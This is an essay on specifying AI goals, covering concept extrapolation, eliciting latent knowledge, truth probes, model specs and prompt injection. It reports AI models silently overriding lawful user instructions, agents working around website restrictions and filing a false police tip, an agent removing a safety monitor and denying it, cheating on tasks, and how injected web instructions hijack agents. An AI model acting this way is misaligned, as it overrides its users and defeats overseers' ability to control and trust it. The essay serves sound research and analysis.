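Examples also become ambiguous when features that used to occur together no longer do. Stuart Armstrong calls this *model splintering*, and the task of extending a concept to the new situation *concept extrapolation*. In his interview with AXRP, he describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". If the AI then gains the ability to change the text, and its reward depends on the text, it can produce unsmiling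 people labelled "happy".

Agents trained on the video game CoinRun made a similar mistake. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agents learned to go right. When the coin was somewhere else, they ignored it.

Armstrong's remedy is for the AI to

1. notice that features which used to go together no longer do;
2. generate several extensions of its goal that all fit the old examples;
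3. choose among them cautiously or get more information.

New examples can help with the second step even if they have no labels. Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another. The training examples show either two zeros or two ones, so the label could depend on the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of individual curves. If the AI then sees many images of a zero above a one, it can infer that the top and bottom digits are the features that can differ from each other. By 2022 his company, Aligned AI, had published a benchmark based on the smiling faces, which tests whether a program can generate both extensions. Armstrong said that fairly standard training methods could do this.

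He suggests making the cautious choice by adding the logarithms of the candidate goals. Suppose one candidate counts smiling people and the other counts "happy" captions. One plan yields 100 smiles and no captions, another yields no smiles and 100 captions, and a third yields 50 of each. Adding the counts gives 100 for every plan. Adding ln(1 + count) for each goal gives 4.6 for the first two plans and 7.9 for the third, so the AI picks the third plan, which does fairly well on both goals.

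Cautiously combining the candidates fails when they are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagined one extension under which his bank balance should always be high, and another under which it should be low once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Both fit everything he has done so far, but no plan satisfies both after that point. Armstrong would use simplicity and people's views about how their values should behave to ignore reversals that have no evidence behind them. That seems sensible, but it brings human judgement back into the method. Armstrong called the cautious combination more of a placeholder than a full method.

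He thinks most of the problem is solved once the right extension is among the candidates. An AI that can't decide between videos of happy people and actual happy people can be cautious or ask. He also believes, but hasn't proved, that an AI with a good world model will find the real-world version fairly easily.

### The two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano and colleagues, uses a case where the people who supply the labels cannot see the difference between two extensions of a concept. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecasts, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good. But some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

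The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast what the camera will show. Its makers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different reporters fit these cases. The *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

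| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond (in training) | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief visibly carries it off (in training) | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The honest translator and the simulator agree on every training example, so training does not favour the translator. If the labels contained predictable mistakes, training would favour the simulator. For example, if people watching the video made 20 such mistakes in 10,000 labels, the simulator would match all 10,000 labels and the translator only 9,980.

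Better labels don't reliably solve this. Someone could plan a theft that fools other people and then label it correctly, but a reporter trained on such labels could imitate an ideal observer who checks for every trick a human could invent. It would still miss a trick based on physics nobody knows. If AI assistants taught people more physics, the reporter could imitate the best-informed person instead. People could adopt whatever world model predicts best, but it might not contain anything they recognise as a diamond.

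Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that uses pairs of worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The camera shows the same picture in both, so the human simulator has to give the same answer. Rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening would therefore put the simulator at a disadvantage. But people can't see which difference between the worlds should change the answer, so a reporter might earn the reward by responding to an irrelevant one.

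### What feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument about the two reporters into theorems. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the AI's own causal model. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that its evaluator would believe. The theorems concern systems that always choose the best policy for their training objective, even when circumstances change:

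- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, every such system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the simulator.

One example is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, "correct" and "what the engineer would call correct" fit the labels equally well. The two concepts differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

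The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training on behaviour can't guarantee honesty, but the resulting system could still be honest if the learner happens to favour the translator. Developers may also be able to examine the system's internal workings. Both theorems assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so a real system could also have the problem of ontology identification.

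### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Since 2021 researchers have tried to get language models to reveal what they know without relying on people for every label. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole set of examples D by itself. Their algorithm searches for labels with a high value of

α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

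where α is a constant. Good labels are therefore easy for the model to predict from each other and don't contradict one another. In one task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts was by a man. It reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for human annotators. The search usually worked well from eight random labels, but often got stuck if every example had a random label at the start.

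The method only finds concepts that stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which poems were better. It did no better than chance because nothing in the poems revealed this preference.

A method can learn the wrong concept when that concept is more salient than the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy examples. When political statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods sorted them by leaning, even when prompted for accuracy. No method was reliable across the tests. Combining several predictors, in the hope that one had learned to predict truth, helped only partly. These results suggest we should not expect too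 much from Armstrong's second step, although the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters.

Probes, which look for a concept in a model's activations, can also fail on cases unlike their training examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for truth transferred well between facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. But their AUC was about 0.55, barely above chance, when the model lied to agree with a user or when the user expected it to lie. A probe trained on all these kinds of cases did well on all of them. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts also transfer poorly to harder factual tasks.

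*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) clearly demonstrates this ambiguity. A model is given a secret digit, 0 or 1, and must tell an ally the true digit and a rival the opposite one. With an ally, the true digit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either. In a model trained to play this game, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

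The model still contained the truth, and examples that separated the two concepts were enough to find it. But Jayabahu could label the conversations with rivals because he had chosen the secret digits. In the vault, nobody has correct labels for the thefts that fool everyone. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the prompt, since the digit appeared explicitly there.

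Telling a model how reliable its evaluator is may reduce the damage from bad labels. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users' wrong answers to simple sums, but included in each prompt a description of how easily the evaluator was swayed. When tested with prompts describing a strict evaluator, which had not appeared in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. Three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement.

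Another method comes close to building the reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. These oracles beat earlier interpretability methods at extracting secrets that models had learned to hide, but they are still far from reliable. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), four oracles named a hidden word between 28% and 53% of the time, with each oracle reading the layer that worked best among those it had trained on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how an oracle's own training can also leave it unable to report particular concepts.

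Asking a model directly can work surprisingly well when it has no reason to mislead anyone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then tests how much of that belief a single stated probability captures. For the best models, that one answer accounts for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it captures much less. This suggests that the best models can express what they believe, but it doesn't show whether they would do so when a false answer earned more reward.

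### When to ask a person

Asking a person a question works best when the person knows the answer and the AI doesn't. One question would have revealed the preference for poems about the sun. Ten yes-or-no questions can also find the right rule among 1,024 that fit the examples, if each answer rules out half of those left.

The AI has to choose the right questions, though. Soares imagines a system that is given examples of happy people and has to learn which features of the examples matter. It spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about elevation. By the time it asks whether brains are necessary, the programmers have long since lost interest. A system with a good model of people could probably guess that brains matter more than wind, but its designers would have to make it use that knowledge when choosing questions.

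Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for present systems, and told AXRP that it ultimately won't work for much more capable ones. A person can choose only among the options the AI presents, and the AI must already know whom to ask, which can be difficult when the ontology changes. People may also have no settled view. Ann can decide about the wall shelves on the spot, but deciding that way is riskier when she can't foresee the consequences.

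Asking doesn't help when the person can't see the difference that matters. Someone who looks at the vault's camera feed will approve of the perfect fake, however carefully the AI asks. Similarly, Ann will say yes if her system asks whether it may throw away the crate labelled "old catalogues", but no if it has looked inside and asks whether it may throw away her tax records. To ask the second question, the system has to tell her what it knows about the crate, as the direct translator would, and not just what she would believe from reading the label.

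## Language models and written principles in place of formal definitions

If a current language model has Ann's request and a list of the storeroom's contents, it will probably notice that people don't usually throw away tax records, and ask her about the crate first. It learned how people use words like "throw away" and "intended" from an enormous amount of text, without being given definitions, and it applies them to new cases much as people do. Its developer can therefore write the specification in English: "Do what Ann meant, and ask her if you aren't sure."

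That sentence isn't a formal definition, because the system that applies it must also interpret it. All correct chess programs give the same answer about whether a position is checkmate, but two models, or two versions of one model, may interpret "what Ann meant" differently.

### Ordinary use as the standard

Some people think ordinary language is better than a formal definition, not just easier to use. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes keeping several superintelligent AIs in isolation while they check each other's proofs of alignment. He argues that ordinary usage fixes the meaning of "aligned", and that a capable AI could infer this meaning from human texts and recordings more reliably than any one person could. A rigid definition could add loopholes that the ordinary word doesn't have.

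The idea goes back to Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of many words is how people use them. This fits the history of explicit criteria quite well, since people change a list of conditions when it conflicts with ordinary use. When Diogenes showed that a plucked chicken met Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped, people changed the definition. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes the character and behaviour it wants its models to have. The constitution uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense, without giving them special definitions.

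But ordinary use doesn't settle cases unlike any that people have discussed, such as Waismann's tiny man, and people can disagree even about familiar ones. Negozio would accept a proof of alignment under any one valid interpretation, which lets the AI choose whichever is easiest to satisfy. Two of Ann's ten colleagues thought "clear the storeroom" meant throwing the contents away, so if any ordinary meaning is good enough, her system may throw them away.

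Negozio also argues that isolated AIs couldn't agree on a false meaning of "aligned", because there are infinitely many false meanings and only one true one. But some false meanings are much more obvious than others. AIs that all learned from human ratings might independently settle on "whatever a human judge would accept as aligned".

### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already made part of the problem much easier. He distinguished understanding what people value from being able to state it in a form others can use, which he called value identification. An AI that only understands what people value might lie or stay silent. Barnett said that solving value identification would give programmers a function that returns the value of any outcome.

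GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant when their literal words implied something else. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe or show an outcome to such a model and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. He didn't claim that this ability would make an AI care about good outcomes. One commenter summarised his argument as a very short program that queries GPT about what is good, a summary Barnett accepted. Even if values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, the program can be short because the complexity is in the model.

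Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good. That takes very little code too, and nobody thinks it solves much of the alignment problem. Another participant answered that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and share all its information. This is a good answer to how the system could get advice, but it doesn't explain why the system would follow it.

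### What MIRI's researchers had said earlier

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting something as simple as what a human would approve of. In his view, the difficulty is getting a concept into an AI's preferences rather than into the part that makes predictions. He thinks the complexity of human wishes matters because it means there is more to transfer and more room for error. Soares similarly recalled that people had expected an AI to learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing people, and had thought the hard part was making it care about those values.

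Their earlier writing supports this. MIRI's research agenda stated that building a system smart enough to work out the intended goals was not enough, because the system would also have to pursue them. A 2013 essay by Bensinger makes the same distinction. It argues that programmers have to write an AI's goal while the AI is still too simple to understand an instruction such as "be friendly". The AI may understand the instruction perfectly later, but by then it has no reason to replace its goal.

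The same sources also support Barnett. The AI in Bensinger's essay faithfully pursues the goal it was given, but the goal is wrong because its programmers couldn't express what they wanted. The agenda called writing out an operator's intentions implausible, if not impossible. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be far from easy. In his Google talk, he said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the result properly to the part of the system that chooses actions. So he had presented specification as one of two hard problems, but by 2023 he attributed most of the difficulty to directing a powerful AI at anything at all.

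Barnett is also right that events happened in an unexpected order. He quotes someone on MIRI's side admitting that Yudkowsky and a colleague hadn't predicted AI would be this good at language this early. Bensinger's 2013 argument assumed that programmers would have to write the goal before the AI could understand them. Developers can still retrain today's models, which already understand "do what Ann meant", and his argument ruled out that option.

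Barnett's argument is weaker in the step from good judgements to a usable goal. He describes the problem as specifying a function "that can be optimized safely", but his evidence is that GPT-4's judgements are about as accurate as an average person's. As with the rule for scoring storeroom plans, high average accuracy isn't enough when an optimiser picks the top-scoring plan. A language model that discusses ethics well could still badly misjudge some of the plans a powerful search could find. Soares similarly replied that the hard part is finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a powerful system optimises for them.

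The two sides also used "human values" differently. GPT-4 could imitate what people say when asked about their values, but their answers may differ greatly from what they would conclude after the long reflection that coherent extrapolated volition requires. Barnett considers such reflection an ideal and not a minimum requirement. He points out that Yudkowsky himself has said he would settle for an AI that almost certainly doesn't kill everyone.

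### Short goals with short rivals

One commenter on Barnett's post described the remaining difficulty more precisely. Once an AI has a good world model M, the relevant quantity is K(g | M), the length of the shortest program for a goal g that can use everything in M. "Do what Ann meant" might take a million bits to specify from scratch, but only 50 with a model that already contains the concept.

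But the same model shortens the descriptions of similar goals. Suppose "do whatever Ann will rate highly" needs only 47 bits, three fewer than the right goal. If training favours goals in proportion to 2^(−K(g | M)), this goal starts out 2³ = 8 times as probable as the right one. Ann's ratings can't correct this, because this goal fits them at least as well. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure them for a real model.

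Language models have made everyday concepts much easier to convey, as Barnett rightly insists. Yudkowsky and his colleagues are also right that conveying a concept to a system doesn't make the system act on it. Nearly all current models can explain what cheating on a task is, yet in Gray Swan's tests they cheated at rates ranging from under 1% to over 60%.

### From a written principle to behaviour

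A company that writes a principle still has to train a model to follow it. One common way to do this has five steps:

1. Staff write the principle, often with an explanation of its purpose.
2. A language model reads it, invents conversations in which it matters, and writes suitable responses.
3. The company trains a new model to imitate those responses.
4. A grader, which may be another model, compares pairs of new responses and picks the one that fits the principle better. Further training makes responses of that kind more likely.
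5. After release, the model receives a request that wasn't in its training and applies what it has learned.

The meaning of the principle can shift at each step. In the second step, the invented conversations may be too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many new examples in OpenAI's document for this. In those examples, several considerations all favour the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. Ann's 500 earlier requests likewise couldn't distinguish "do what Ann said" from "do what Ann meant".

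The grader in the fourth step can also misapply the principle. If it tends to favor responses that mention safety, the model may learn to mention safety whether or not its plan is safe. A model that learns exactly what the grader rewards is the kind of evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe.

A model may also learn something broader than the rule. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. This is one reason Anthropic mostly explains its aims and sets few absolute prohibitions.

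Anthropic wants Claude to interpret unclear passages in its constitution in whatever way makes the whole document most coherent, which is close to what judges do with statutes. But unlike most judges, Claude helps train its successors. Anthropic uses it to write training examples based on the constitution and to rank responses, so a version that misreads a passage could pass the misreading on to later versions.

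OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with its own document, the Model Spec, and found rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures measure agreement with one way of grading the answers, so they would not reveal any misreading of the Spec that the model and the grader share. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

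Companies have had little outside help with writing these principles. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance for developers and lists eight open problems.

### Literal and liberal readings

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* included a small version of Ann's problem, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The edition of 29 October 2026 relies more on the model's judgement to avoid such mistakes. OpenAI says that as its models become more capable and take actions with larger consequences, they will increasingly meet situations that their instructions don't address, and will need to understand people's intentions and values to handle these well.

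The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. A new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, where its abilities are most useful. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have already made.

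This differs from the definitions based on reflection, under which an AI works out the result of the reflection and acts on it. Under the Spec, a model that knew where Fred's diamond was would tell him to look in box B. Ann's system would tell her about the tax records and then do as she asked. The Spec therefore doesn't need to define what Ann would want if she knew more. The model still has to decide what is worth raising, because asking Ann about each of 200 boxes would save her little or no work.

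OpenAI also limits how far this judgement extends. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one that its models should pursue independently. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a huge number of people.

Mowshowitz thinks the Spec increasingly differs from Anthropic's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue rather than principles for action. He also criticises OpenAI for treating passages about kindness and loving humanity as matters of style and removing them. In an earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, he doubts that telling very capable systems to "do what I mean" will be enough, although language models are good at following that instruction.

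Some models often interpret instructions too liberally. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear and lawful work instructions, such as writing up payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. It measured how often each model weakened or changed the instruction without telling the user.

| Model | Instructions silently changed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
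| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than Claude, combined | 5.8% |

The gap was especially wide in healthcare, finance and human resources. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of the changes, it replied in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. These replies suggest that Claude often understood the request, though a model's explanation of its earlier behaviour isn't very reliable evidence.

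The comparison can't establish that Anthropic's emphasis on judgement is to blame, because Claude's training differs from other models' in many ways. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Whether a change "weakens" an instruction is also a matter of judgement. A lawyer might regard an added warning as part of a competent draft, but would normally mention it to the client, which these models didn't do.

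### Which words count as instructions

Before a model can interpret an instruction, it has to recognise which words are instructions. Ann's system may read her request, a supplier's email and forty web pages on waste disposal during one task. Many of these contain commands, and someone may have put a command on a web page to mislead AI agents.

OpenAI's answer is a ranking of sources by authority, called the chain of command. In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), it comes directly after the basic definitions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. For Ann's office, the ranking might look like this:

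| Text | Source | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| "Never expose private personal information" | OpenAI's firm limits | Nobody can override it |
| "Don't order anything that costs over £500" | The developer of the office system | Ann can't override it unless the developer lets her |
| "Clear the storeroom by Friday" | Ann, as the user | Binding within the limits above |
| "Keep answers brief" | A default guideline | Gives way even to hints about what Ann prefers |
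| "Send all the boxes to our depot by Thursday" | An email that the system reads | None by default |

The system should still treat the supplier's command as information, because Ann may need to know that the supplier wants the boxes. Anthropic has a similar ranking, with itself at the top, followed by the businesses that build on Claude and then users. Its constitution says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude shouldn't obey them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding how to carry out the user's request.

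The ranking replaces a hard question about meaning with an easier one about where the text came from. It also avoids defining "human". Under Anthropic's constitution, whether someone counts as a user depends on their role in the conversation, and another AI can fill that role. This has the same weakness as defining Ann's instructions by her account, since anyone who types at her keyboard counts as the user.

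Knowing where an instruction came from doesn't settle every case either. Ann might write, "Follow the instructions in the supplier's email." The supplier's instruction to send the boxes then has her authority. If the supplier also asks for the company's bank password in that email, she almost certainly didn't mean to authorise that, but both requests have the same origin. The model has to infer how much authority she meant to delegate, which again requires the concept of an intended outcome.

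Markers in the text label which parts come from the developer, the user or a web page. But the model processes everything as one long sequence, and training makes it likely, not certain, to treat the parts differently. A correct proof can guarantee that a garage-door opener never opens without the key, but there is no comparable guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions in a web page.

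Small error rates matter because agents read so much. Suppose that when a page contains a command, a model wrongly obeys it one time in 1,000. If the model reads 500 such pages, the probability that it obeys at least one command is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Attackers can also try many wordings and keep the ones that work, which exposes the model's errors much as optimisation exposes loopholes in a rule.

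OpenAI found in tests that its later models follow the chain of command better than earlier ones. Hidden instructions remain a serious problem, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list defences against them among the research priorities for AI agents. They also recommend giving each agent as few permissions as possible. If Ann's system has no access to the bank password, it can't reveal the password even if it mistakes someone else for its user. A list of permissions is a small formal specification that works without defining "instruction".

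### Restrictions that Claude worked around

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted in ways nobody intended on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

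These cases show that training on written principles doesn't reliably make a model stop at a restriction, but they don't show whether the model misunderstood the restriction. A blocked page can mean that the site is faulty or that the visitor isn't allowed to continue. A model could assume a fault and look for another route, as a helpful colleague might, or it could recognise a prohibition and look for another route anyway. The second would be the failure Yudkowsky and his colleagues had in mind.

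A model might also treat a real website as part of a test. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Model Spec says that OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise.

Developers could test these explanations by repeating a task with different wording, as Hoang's chess experiment did. If Claude stops once the page states that access is forbidden and that the site is real, ambiguity was probably a large part of the cause. If it carries on, a clearer definition of the restriction won't help much. The number of incidents doesn't measure how often Claude met a restriction and stopped.

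Constantin reports that an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor in the same month and then denied doing so. This case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. An agent might mistake a monitor for a software fault and remove it, but the denial needs a different explanation, such as the agent keeping a poor record of its actions or trying to hide them.
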